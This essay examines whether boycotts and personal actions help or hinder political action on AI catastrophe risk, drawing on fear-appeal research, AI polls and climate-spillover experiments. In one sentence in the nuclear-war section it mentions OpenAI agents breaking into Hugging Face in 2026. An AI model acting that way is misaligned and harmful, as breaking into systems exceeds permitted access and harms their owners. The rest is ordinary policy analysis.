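Anyone deciding whether to join or promote a boycott over AI catastrophe can ask five questions. The table gives the answers for QuitGPT, which was never meant to prevent a catastrophe, and for Marcus's proposal.

| Question | QuitGPT | Marcus's boycott |
|---|---|---|
| **Target:** Can the company grant the demand, and does it need the boycotters' good opinion? | Yes. OpenAI can meet the demands, and QuitGPT says ChatGPT's users tend to be young and progressive. | Partly. It targets every frontier developer, and each can blame the others. |
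| **Demand:** Would meeting it make a catastrophe less likely? | Slightly, if less political money from the industry made regulation easier. | Yes, if developers really paused. |
| **Substitute:** What will people use instead, and does it add to the same risk? | Often Claude or Gemini, which do. | Search engines and other older tools, which mostly don't. |
| **Measure:** Can anyone count the people who stopped paying or using the product? | Only roughly. The public total includes people who shared a post. | No. There is no public count. |
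| **End condition:** Will everyone know when the company has done enough? | Mostly. OpenAI must meet the demands and let others verify it. | No. He gives no test for when developers have their house in order. |

Organisers could easily fix some of these weaknesses. QuitGPT could report the number of cancellations separately from the number of shared posts, and Marcus could name a test that a developer must pass before people return. Choosing what people should use instead is harder. Organisers who let people move to another frontier developer should say what that developer does better and why the difference makes a catastrophe less likely. If they can't, they should ask people to stop paying for frontier models altogether, and expect fewer to agree.

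## Whether having no personal action makes people disengage

The lack of household actions probably isn't enough on its own to make people disengage from AI risk. Psychologists expect frightened people to turn away when they see nothing useful to do, but phoning a legislator counts as useful if the caller believes it will help. In 2026 Americans' concern about AI stayed high, and by some measures grew, even though almost nobody offered them household actions. Far fewer Americans rank AI among the country's biggest problems, or trust the government to handle it, than say they are concerned about it.

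### How fear leads to action or avoidance

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, one of the most common theories of how people respond to frightening messages, such as cancer warnings on cigarette packets.

A smoker who reads a warning about lung cancer first judges the threat by considering how bad the disease would be and how likely he is to get it. *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library* explains that if either seems low, he ignores the warning without considering what to do.

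If the threat seems real, he becomes afraid and asks whether quitting would lower his risk (response efficacy) and whether he could manage it (self-efficacy). If he thinks both are true, he tries to reduce the danger, perhaps by ringing a helpline. Witte called this danger control. If he thinks quitting wouldn't help or that he couldn't do it, he stays afraid and tries to reduce the fear instead. He might avoid looking at the packet, decide that doctors exaggerate, or reject the message. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes these reactions as fear control.

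For AI, the model predicts that people who find a catastrophe far-fetched will ignore the warning, whatever anyone asks them to do. The arts reporter took the warning seriously enough to ask what she could do, so her next step depends on the answer. If she hears of something she can do and thinks would help, she will probably do it. If she doesn't, she is likely to start skipping articles about AI or decide that the researchers are exaggerating, and a scarier article would make either reaction more likely.

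A call to Congress would work just as well as a task done at home, as long as the person feels able to make it and expects it to help. The lack of household actions should therefore matter mainly for people who also think political action is useless or beyond their ability.

The model doesn't fit AI perfectly, because researchers mostly use it for health campaigns, in which people can protect themselves. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk even if nobody else quits. The arts reporter can't protect herself with a phone call alone, so she also has to judge whether enough other people will call and whether legislators will listen.

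It is also hard to tell fear control from ordinary doubt. Someone who reads Jacob Coxon's posts, finds no evidence in them and dismisses the warning may just be reasoning well.

### Whether fear backfires without a remedy

Researchers have pooled many experiments on frightening messages, mostly about health. Witte and Mike Allen's meta-analysis (2000) supported the model. It found that strong warnings with convincing advice changed behaviour the most, while strong warnings with weak advice produced the most defensive reactions. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists it among three meta-analyses which found that telling people how to face a threat helps.

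Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015) covered 127 papers and about 27,000 people, and found no circumstances in which fear backfired. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw a frightening message moved further towards what it recommended than about 61 per cent of people who saw a milder message or none. The figure was about 67 per cent when the message included advice on how to respond, and 58 per cent when it didn't. Advice roughly doubled the effect, but fear still helped a little without it.

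A smaller meta-analysis from 2013, by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, was less encouraging. It covered six studies that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and measured what people did. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* compares the 2013 and 2015 results and calls the evidence mixed. The results may differ partly because the larger analysis also counted changes in attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift than behaviour.

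Neither analysis shows what would happen with AI. A smoker knows he could quit even if a cigarette warning doesn't mention it, but someone who reads a warning about extinction may not be able to think of any remedy. The 58 per cent figure could therefore be too optimistic for AI. Experiments also tend to miss avoidance, because researchers put the message in front of people, whereas the arts reporter can close the article.

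### Which AI messages people prefer

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 of these questions, seeing each message about three times.

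Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Messages about extinction did worst, and even among people aged 18 to 24 they ranked only fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They took these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the same things happen with AI.

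The lack of a personal action isn't among their explanations, and it doesn't fit the results very well. Workers can't stop AI from replacing people by changing what they buy, yet messages about jobs did best. In focus groups, people rarely linked the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore do well because people see retraining as a way to protect themselves, which would fit Witte's model. But a household can do no more about weapons of mass destruction than about extinction, and messages about weapons still did better.

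A ranking also can't show how persuasive each message was. One theme had to come last even if all the messages would get many people to sign a petition, or if none would get anyone to sign. Respondents only predicted what would move them, and the researchers didn't vary the action they offered, so the test can't show whether a more convincing action would have helped the extinction messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025, even after prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the press reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. People who never searched for extinction may have been avoiding a frightening subject, or they may not have believed the threat, in which case a household action would be little help.

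### An evening about extinction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience thought before and after hearing the extinction argument in full at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

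The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61 per cent stayed in the same range, 33 per cent moved up and 7 per cent moved down. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, of whom nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

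If frightening people without giving them a remedy usually led to immediate denial, more of the audience should have lowered their estimates. But these people had chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Avoidance would also be hard to detect, because forty people filled in the first survey but not the second, and anyone who left because the talk upset them would be among those forty.

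Kestin and Soares asked people about the probability of catastrophe, how confident they were in their answer, whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, their occupation, and how much they already knew. The share who strongly agreed that it should be a priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent, but Kestin and Soares didn't measure action, and someone can agree with that and still do nothing.

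### Concern about AI without household actions

Polls suggest that most Americans are worried about AI risk, which one would not expect if having nothing to do at home made people turn away from it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published about three weeks after Coxon resigned, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Some of them may not have been thinking of rogue AI. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own.

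Fear of AI has also become widespread, even though people have had far fewer household actions to take against AI risk than against climate change. In 2023, 64 per cent of people across 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious problem, while only 26 per cent said the same of AI, according to GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023). Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. The two surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so they can't show how much opinion shifted.

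Whether concern about AI rose during 2026 depends on the question pollsters asked. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good grew from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, with concern rising among young adults. In late September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rapid increase in concern. Yet the Quinnipiac poll found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had changed little since March.

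The best evidence on change comes from a survey that interviewed mostly the same people in February and March and again in June and July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no clear change in the share who expected AI to affect the country negatively (42 per cent, then 39 per cent), but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

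This is roughly what Witte's model would predict, because residents can go to a planning meeting and sometimes stop a data centre. But they may also have been thinking about their electricity bills. In a poll reported in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026), 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, ahead of job losses at 21 per cent.

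The share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month also rose between the two rounds of the Annenberg survey, from 16 to 21 per cent. The survey didn't ask why, so it is unclear whether any of them were trying to reduce a risk.

These polls make widespread denial less likely, but they don't rule out avoidance. Someone can tell a pollster that she is worried about AI and still skip every article about it.

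### Worried, but about other things first

Few people treat AI as urgent. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and no more than 1 per cent named technology between April and September 2026 (*Most Important Problem*). This fits Wiblin's view that AI isn't yet a high priority for most people. He expects that to change quickly, because opinion is already shifting and future AI incidents could cause sudden jumps in concern.

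Climate change ranks no higher than AI, even after decades of advice about cars, flights and recycling, so the lack of household actions may not explain AI's low ranking. Only about 1 per cent of Americans name the environment or climate as the most important problem. Yet *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* (Jones, 2026) reports that 44 per cent worry about climate change a great deal, close to the record of 46 per cent. Respondents to Gallup's question weigh every problem against prices, immigration and whatever else is in the news, so an issue can worry millions of people and barely appear in the results.

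### Who feels powerless

There is plenty of evidence that people doubt anyone will control AI, but much less about whether they feel powerless themselves. The closest evidence is a survey used by Trippenbach and colleagues, for which the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, interviewed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents tended to see AI as something that happens to them, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe as disempowering.

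Most of the other data are about trust in institutions:

- **Government policy:** Two-thirds of Americans think it probably or certainly won't ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News.
- **Regulators:** In a Fox News poll cited by RealClearPolling, 36 per cent were confident in January 2026 that the federal government could regulate AI properly. That was slightly fewer than the 39 per cent in 2023.
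- **Political parties:** Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).
- **AI companies:** Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent have little or no trust in their leaders.

These doubts could discourage political action, perhaps especially among Democrats. In YouGov's poll, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. CBS News found that most Democrats also doubt government policy will work, while Republicans are divided.

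But distrust can also motivate people. A Democrat who thinks a Republican administration is failing to control AI has a reason to campaign against it. People can also distrust the government and still know what they want it to do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

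### Falling faith in personal climate action

Having household actions to take doesn't seem to have kept people feeling effective against climate change. According to *The Wrong Apocalypse* (Cymposium, 2026), the share of people who believe that their own actions matter has dropped since 2021 in all 31 countries covered by an Ipsos report. Concern about the climate stayed high over the same period.

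This is a second-hand account in an opinion essay, and how to interpret it depends on the exact question asked. Ipsos has long asked people whether they would be failing future generations if individuals like them didn't act now. If the finding comes from that question, it may reflect a weaker sense of duty more than a loss of confidence that the actions work.

If people really have lost faith, some may have done so because they learned that the actions they were taking, such as recycling, save little carbon. Others may have given up on governments. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans consider climate change a very or moderately big problem, but only a quarter of those people think the world is equipped to deal with it. The nurse may know that skipping a transatlantic flight saves 1.6 tonnes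 and still feel it is pointless while her government scraps climate policies.

Campaigners may not be able to keep people engaged by inventing a household action for AI. Even the best climate actions, which have measurable effects, may not have kept people convinced that their own efforts matter. An AI action with no measurable effect would probably do worse.

### Shelters, marches and nuclear war

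Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because people who feared it also had almost nothing to give up at home. *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), a research review by the psychologist Susan Fiske, found that the typical American expected a nuclear war to be horrific and didn't expect to survive one, yet seldom worried about it and did little to prevent it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this kind of detachment "psychic numbing". But people may seldom worry because they have jobs, children and bills to think about, rather than because they are suppressing their fear.

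A minority became very active. In June 1982, about a million people rallied in New York for nuclear disarmament, without needing a household action to get them started. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw's *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983) compared people who campaigned to prevent a war with people who prepared to survive one. Campaigners had more faith that citizens could help prevent a war, while survivalists had more faith that they could live through it. Fiske also found that activists were unusually confident in political action.

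These findings fit Witte's model, but they don't show that confidence came before activism. People who join a campaign meet others who believe in it and may see it win a local vote, so their confidence could come from taking part.

Nuclear war was also easier to imagine than an AI catastrophe is. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that in 1983, when the television film *The Day After* depicted a nuclear attack on the United States, millions of people still remembered the Second World War. Many had lived through the bombing of cities, and those who hadn't were familiar with pictures of Hiroshima. AI has never destroyed a city, so people who want to make the danger feel real have to point to smaller events, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

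## Whether personal actions replace political action or lead to it

On average, personal actions seem to have little effect on political action. In climate experiments, thinking about what they do at home sometimes makes people slightly less willing to support a carbon tax or vote for the climate, and sometimes slightly more. If AI is similar, the lack of household actions isn't depriving campaigners of many callers or marchers. Inventing a household action could lose them a few, depending on how they present it.

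### How one action affects the next

A personal action might replace a political one in two ways. Suppose the nurse has kept her thermostat low all winter, and a canvasser asks her to support a carbon tax. She might refuse because she feels she has already done her part. Psychologists call this moral licensing, although *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) points out that several studies have questioned whether it is real. She might also refuse because she thinks households like hers are making enough progress without a tax.

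Personal action could also replace political action without giving people a sense of achievement. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue in *Costly Distractions* that individual and government solutions compete for people's limited attention. Someone who has just spent ten minutes thinking about thermostats may not be thinking about taxes. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) urge behavioural scientists who work on changing individuals to consider such side effects. Their argument is a broader version of the complaint about BP's footprint calculator.

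But the nurse might support the tax. After a winter of saving energy, she may see herself as someone who protects the climate, and refusing would feel inconsistent. *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?* describes the hope that small acts set off a chain leading to more demanding ones. Other people can also draw her into political action. If she starts cycling to work, she may join a club that lobbies the council for bike lanes.

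If personal actions replace political action more than they lead to it, the people who have done most at home should be the least willing to support a climate policy, especially one that would cost them money. If the reverse is true, those people should be the most willing, particularly if they acted out of concern for the climate rather than to cut their bills.

Both processes can also happen in the same person. Institute for PR's *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three surveys of almost 6,000 Americans by Karine Lacroix and colleagues. Reminding people of their past climate actions strengthened both their feeling that they had done enough and their sense of being environmentally minded. Their willingness to act collectively didn't fall, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out.

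People who do more at home also tend to support climate policy more, but that doesn't show that personal action leads to political action. Sharpe, Perlaviciute and Steg (2021) found that this link weakened or disappeared once they took account of how much people cared about the environment. The nurse may save energy and support a carbon tax because she is worried about the climate, without either leading to the other. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who thinks about personal action first.

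### Energy saving in Japan

The best-known evidence that personal actions replace political action comes from Japan, where a national campaign encouraged people to save electricity after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people and asked how much they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them also received a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that people who got the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support the tax.

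Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel they had done enough, so they thought the government "shouldn't make them do more". Some of his other results support this. He later sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), which covers more than 14,000 people, also found a larger effect among those who had done more.

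In one survey, people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15 per cent less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who cared most about the environment. People are unlikely to feel they have done enough just by agreeing that recycling matters, so a shift of attention might explain this result instead. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good made people oppose government action, with inconclusive results.

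The experiment tested the effect of reminding people that they had saved energy, not the effect of saving it. Both groups had lived through the same campaign and had presumably saved about the same amount of electricity. The checklist only changed what one group had in mind when they reached the question about the tax. Werfel warned against applying the results to people who spend their lives being environmentally conscious and campaigning for government action.

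### When an easy solution is on offer

People may also turn against a hard solution when they hear about an easy one, even if they have done nothing themselves. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, draws on a set of experiments from 2019 about a "nudge" that put households on renewable electricity by default but let them opt out. In the first experiment, with about 200 people, 70 per cent supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer, compared with 55 per cent when they could also choose the nudge.

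When the researchers offered a nudge about retirement savings instead, support for the carbon tax stayed the same, so people weren't just reluctant to pick two policies. The green nudge seems to have let them believe the problem had a painless solution. In another experiment, asking about the nudge first reduced support for the tax from 70 to 60 per cent. When the researchers explained that the nudge would cut emissions only a little, support for the tax was 72 per cent, and people still liked the nudge about as much.

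Raimi recommends telling people how much a small action achieves compared with government policy, because people who know it is only a small step have less reason to think that it makes the policy unnecessary.

### Who pays for the policy

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, suspected that Werfel's result depended on the tax and on how he asked people about their behaviour. They split 3,182 Americans into three groups. The first group was given a list of 13 ways to save energy, such as turning off fans, and ticked the ones they did. The second ticked the same list and then wrote a sentence or two about how these actions related to their values. The third did neither.

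Everyone then read about a carbon tax of $50 a tonne. One version said it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and the other said polluting industries would pay. The checklist reduced support only among people who were told consumers would pay and who hadn't written about their values, and the effect was small (0.16 standard deviations). People who had filled in the checklist were more likely to say the tax was unfair because they already did a lot.

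Among people who did neither task, support was 0.98 standard deviations higher when industry paid, an effect about six times as large as the checklist's. A campaigner worried about losing support for a carbon tax should therefore spend more time on how she describes who pays than on whether her audience has been praised for recycling.

About a third of those who wrote about their values mentioned saving money, which is also a reason to oppose a tax. So in a second study, with 1,599 people, Sparkman and colleagues asked for reasons other than money and added questions about identity and how people in society should behave. All participants read the version in which consumers paid. Support was 50 per cent among people who did no task, 45 per cent among those who only ticked the list, and 57 per cent among those who also answered the questions.

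The 5-point drop could easily be chance, but the 7-point rise is less likely to be. When Sparkman and colleagues pooled the two studies, the checklist alone reduced support slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Personal action therefore seems to replace political action, but only weakly, and a few questions about why people act can make it lead to political action instead. However, campaigners can't often get people to write short essays about their identity, and a slogan about values might not have the same effect.

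### What the pooled studies found

Reviews of many experiments also find little spillover. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies in which researchers got people to change one green behaviour and then measured another. Geiger and colleagues (2021) updated this work with 38 studies and 26,613 people. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, where a positive number means the first action led to more of the second.

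| Effect on | Maki and colleagues | Geiger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions to take another green action | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Taking another green action | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Support for policy | −0.01 | – |

Changing one behaviour makes people slightly more inclined to say they will do something else, but hardly changes what they do. Geiger and colleagues put the average effect on behaviour plausibly between −0.13 and +0.16, so it could be slightly negative or slightly positive.

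Much of this research is about how one household action affects another, such as whether saving energy affects saving water. Only about 17 of Maki and colleagues' 77 results seem to concern support for policy, the closest of the three outcomes to political action. An average near zero can also result from opposite effects cancelling out, such as the fall and the rise in Sparkman and colleagues' second study.

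### Teaching people which lifestyle changes work

The most worrying recent result comes from the experiment in which Goldwert and colleagues taught Americans which personal actions save the most carbon. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how far they could commit to 21 personal actions and five collective ones. The collective actions were voting for pro-climate candidates, joining a march, leaving a bank that invests in fossil fuels, donating to an environmental group and promoting climate action at work.

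One group then guessed how each personal action ranked and saw the right answer, a second group only saw the answers, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone rated their commitments again. Commitment to the collective actions fell by 0.9 points in the control group, by 2.1 among those who only saw the answers, and by 2.7 among those who guessed first.

The lessons therefore reduced commitment to collective action by 1.2 to 1.8 points more than the novel did. Such a drop would lower a rating of 60 to between 58 and 59. It would matter little for one person but could matter in a close election if millions of people had the same lesson and voted accordingly.

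A feeling of having done enough doesn't explain this result very well, because participants hadn't yet cut anything. They had spent several minutes looking at a ranking that included recycling and dogs. It left out voting because the researchers could find no solid estimates of how much carbon collective actions save. Some participants may have concluded that voting mattered less, and others may just have been thinking about flights and diets. Goldwert and colleagues suggest that information about the effects of collective action might have reduced or reversed the fall.

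The researchers also excluded the answer "I already do this" from the analysis, so the result leaves out the people campaigners would least like to lose. The fall in commitment to marching, for example, comes from people who didn't already march. It doesn't show that regular marchers would stop marching after learning about the carbon emissions from flying.

In the same data, how easy people found a personal action predicted their commitment to it better than how effective they thought it was. For collective actions, perceived effectiveness was the better predictor. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that showing people that marches work may raise turnout more than making marches more convenient. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability concludes that lifestyle advice should come with support for collective action.

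### Planning one kind of action

The effect of planning one action seems to spread to other actions of the same kind, but not between personal and collective action. In *Action planning interventions to promote individual and collective climate action*, Lydic, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to plan a personal action such as driving less, a collective one such as contacting an elected official, or neither. Their main analysis covers 1,586 people.

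After either kind of planning, people said they were more likely to take the type of action they had planned. The effect also spread to actions they hadn't planned, but only within the same type. Planning to drive less made people keener on other personal actions, with no detectable spillover to contacting officials, while planning to contact an official made them keener on other collective actions. This is evidence against both the idea that household actions lead to political action and the fear that they replace it.

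Planning a collective action also did more to convince people that climate actions, including personal ones, have an impact. Asking for political action first may therefore not weaken their belief that what they do at home matters.

Exercises that get people to think about the future in general can increase both personal and collective action. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, several of the same researchers tested 17 approaches on 7,624 Americans, and these exercises were the best at motivating both kinds of action. Some people imagined living through a future shaped by climate change, and others wrote a letter for a child they were close to, to be read when the child was an adult.

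Telling people how much carbon each action saves was less useful. It reliably convinced them that the actions had an impact, but didn't consistently make them more willing to act. Believing that an action works may go along with commitment to collective action, but evidently isn't always enough to make people willing to act.

### Asking for political action directly

Campaigners don't need to start with a household action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways to encourage climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans. The outcomes included political and financial support, joining advocacy groups, and committing to share information and attend events.

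The most consistently effective approach was to tell people about successful campaigns and say that taking part would make them happier and bring them closer to others. One example was the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group said to have helped pass climate policies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Participants also wrote about their own experiences of acting with others. The approach increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points.

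That figure is the largest of several effects of the best of the 17 approaches, so a campaign that copied the approach should expect a smaller effect. The experiment also didn't compare asking for advocacy directly with asking for a household action first. But it does show that a short message can make people more willing to act politically without a household action first.

A message about what a group can achieve worked best among Democrats, while an appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure and sacred also had positive effects among Republicans.

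### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Some ask people to mark their intentions on a slider, which takes little effort, and Geiger and colleagues point out that intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* reports a stricter test, in which people did a real task for the environment and then had the chance to sign an environmental petition. Doing the task made no difference to whether they signed, regardless of how difficult the task was. But the task was unfamiliar, so people may not have seen it as a sign of who they were, as they might with cycling or eating vegetarian food.

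How researchers present the first action also matters. A long checklist invites people to count up everything they have done, but in Werfel's surveys a checklist with a single easy action had no significant effect. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* gives the example of having recycled at least one item in the past week. Few people would think that recycling one item was their full share of the work on climate change.

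People's reasons for acting can also change the result. In Geiger and colleagues' review, positive spillover was most likely when people had a choice, received an explanation and acted because it was right. It was less likely when money was involved. Raimi adds that similar actions reinforce each other, so someone who buys an efficient car may be more willing to support fuel-efficiency rules for car makers. By contrast, promoting plastic recycling to students reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund.

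Guilt and fear are less promising motives. *Identity and Guilt as Mediators of Pro-environmental Spillover* explains that, in theory, acting out of guilt should lead to negative spillover, though researchers have rarely tested this. A person who gives up beef to stop feeling guilty has no further reason to act once the guilt has gone. Sparkman and colleagues describe the same risk with actions taken to relieve fear.

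Finally, researchers have asked different people about different policies. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found that personal action replaced support for national climate policy among respondents in the agricultural sector, for whom such policy could be expensive. In Lacroix's surveys, reminders of past action didn't change support for a carbon tax on individuals but increased support for one on companies.

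### If a personal action replaced politics on AI

All of these experiments are about the environment, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. The most obvious difference is that people worried about an AI catastrophe have few personal actions that could replace political ones. If the arts reporter had a chatbot subscription, she could tell a canvasser that she had cancelled it, whereas the nurse can mention her heat pump, her diet and her holidays by train.

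If personal action did replace political action, however, the loss would be worse for efforts to reduce AI risk than for those to limit climate change. Suppose a climate group persuades 200 people to give up a transatlantic return flight, and some of them later skip a march because they feel they have done enough. The group has lost some marchers but still avoided about 320 tonnes of emissions.

Suppose an AI group emails 10,000 worried people, and 500 of them phone a legislator. The group then tries adding a request to cancel chatbot subscriptions. If 200 people cancel at $20 a month, AI companies lose $48,000 a year, which OpenAI alone earns in about half a minute at its September 2026 rate of almost $50 billion a year. If the extra request also raises or lowers the number of calls by 5 per cent, the group gains or loses 25 calls. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case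 for the extra request depends almost entirely on how it affects other actions, whereas skipping a flight is worthwhile by itself.

There are two reasons to expect personal actions to reduce support for AI regulation less than support for a carbon tax. First, most proposals for controlling AI, such as compulsory safety tests, would put the direct costs on companies, and in Sparkman and colleagues' first study the checklist didn't reduce support for a tax that industry paid. Second, someone who has given up chatbots has a selfish reason to support government restrictions on them, because she would lose little, just as someone who has sold her car loses little from a tax on petrol.

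But some features of AI make replacement more likely. People who act after reading that AI could kill everyone often act out of fear, and cancelling a subscription may relieve that fear. Campaigners can also make a small action sound sufficient. QuitGPT's organisers said their supporters' cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, and someone who believed this might reasonably feel she had done her part. Telling her that her $20 makes almost no difference to OpenAI should reduce that risk, but it might also discourage her from cancelling.

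Protecting one's own household could have a similar effect. A family that agrees on a code word against voice-cloning scams may feel that it has dealt with the risks of AI, although the code word does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether politics needs an easy first step

The other worry is that people concerned about AI have no easy first step. Someone who has never been politically active can start acting on climate change by cooking lentils instead of meat, and may later meet people who invite her to a meeting. With AI, the first request she gets may be to call Congress, which she may find too daunting.

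The experiments suggest that a household action wouldn't do much to lead someone to phone a legislator. In Lydic and colleagues' study, planning one collective action made people keener on others, but planning a personal action didn't make them keener on collective ones. If that holds for AI, an easier political action, such as signing a petition or talking to a friend about the risk, would be a better first step, and people worried about AI have plenty of those to choose from.

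Placing responsibility on companies and governments does not necessarily make individuals passive. *Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors* (2016) reports that stressing everyone's shared responsibility for causing climate change, rather than each person's own, increased donations by about 7 per cent among members of environmental groups. Most people have done far less to cause AI risk than climate change, but the result is a reason to doubt that people act only when they feel personally to blame.

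The best argument for household actions is that these experiments were too short to measure their long-term effects. Most lasted a few minutes, and people usually took part alone. They can't show what happens to someone who cycles to work for ten years, comes to think of herself as a cyclist, and hears from other cyclists every time the council plans a new road. Contact like this could make people much more likely to take political action without the effect showing up in an online survey.

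But that kind of contact usually comes from a group, and people worried about AI can join a group without giving anything up first. A boycott may be their closest equivalent to the cyclist's route, because it combines a personal change with a public cause. Days after the QuitGPT campaign took off, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters. Some may have started by cancelling a subscription, and others may have been activists who would have come anyway, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they cancelled or became activists first.

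## Choosing and testing what to ask of people worried about AI

Groups that campaign on AI catastrophe already almost always ask people for political action. They know much less about which of these requests people will carry out, and whether those people go on to do more. Anyone choosing a request should start from a decision they want a legislator or company to make, find something their audience can do to influence it, and test the request on a few thousand people before sending it to everyone.

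### What organisations ask for now

Most current requests involve talking, signing, writing or turning up. Wiblin includes posting on social media among his seven projects because, he says, someone is paying for bot farms that flood X with posts against regulation. Only large numbers of real people can correct the impression this gives politicians and journalists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to create an "off-switch", meaning the treaties and infrastructure they would need to shut down hazardous AI projects. On its *Take Action* page, from about 2024, MIRI mainly asks readers to start conversations about the risk. It also asks for donations and suggests careers.

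The environmental group Food & Water Watch also has a ready-made letter to Congress, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, supporting a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

Team Human's statement, *#TeamHuman*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The online creators who promote it have more than 300 million subscribers combined, though many people must subscribe to several of them. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

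Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked people to leave work or class on 20 October 2026, or to host their own walkout. The American advocacy group, which launched that August, also invited people to sign a demand to freeze AI. *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) asks Californians to join a local group and phone their state legislators.

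The table sorts these requests, along with Craven's script for calling Congress. Talking and posting again count as political.

| Who asks | Political requests | Personal requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin (first three projects) | Talk to friends, post on social media, contact representatives | None | None |
| MIRI, *Take Action* | Start conversations | None | Donate, change career |
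| Craven | Call Congress | None | None |
| Food & Water Watch | Send a letter to Congress | None | None |
| Team Human | Sign a statement | None | None |
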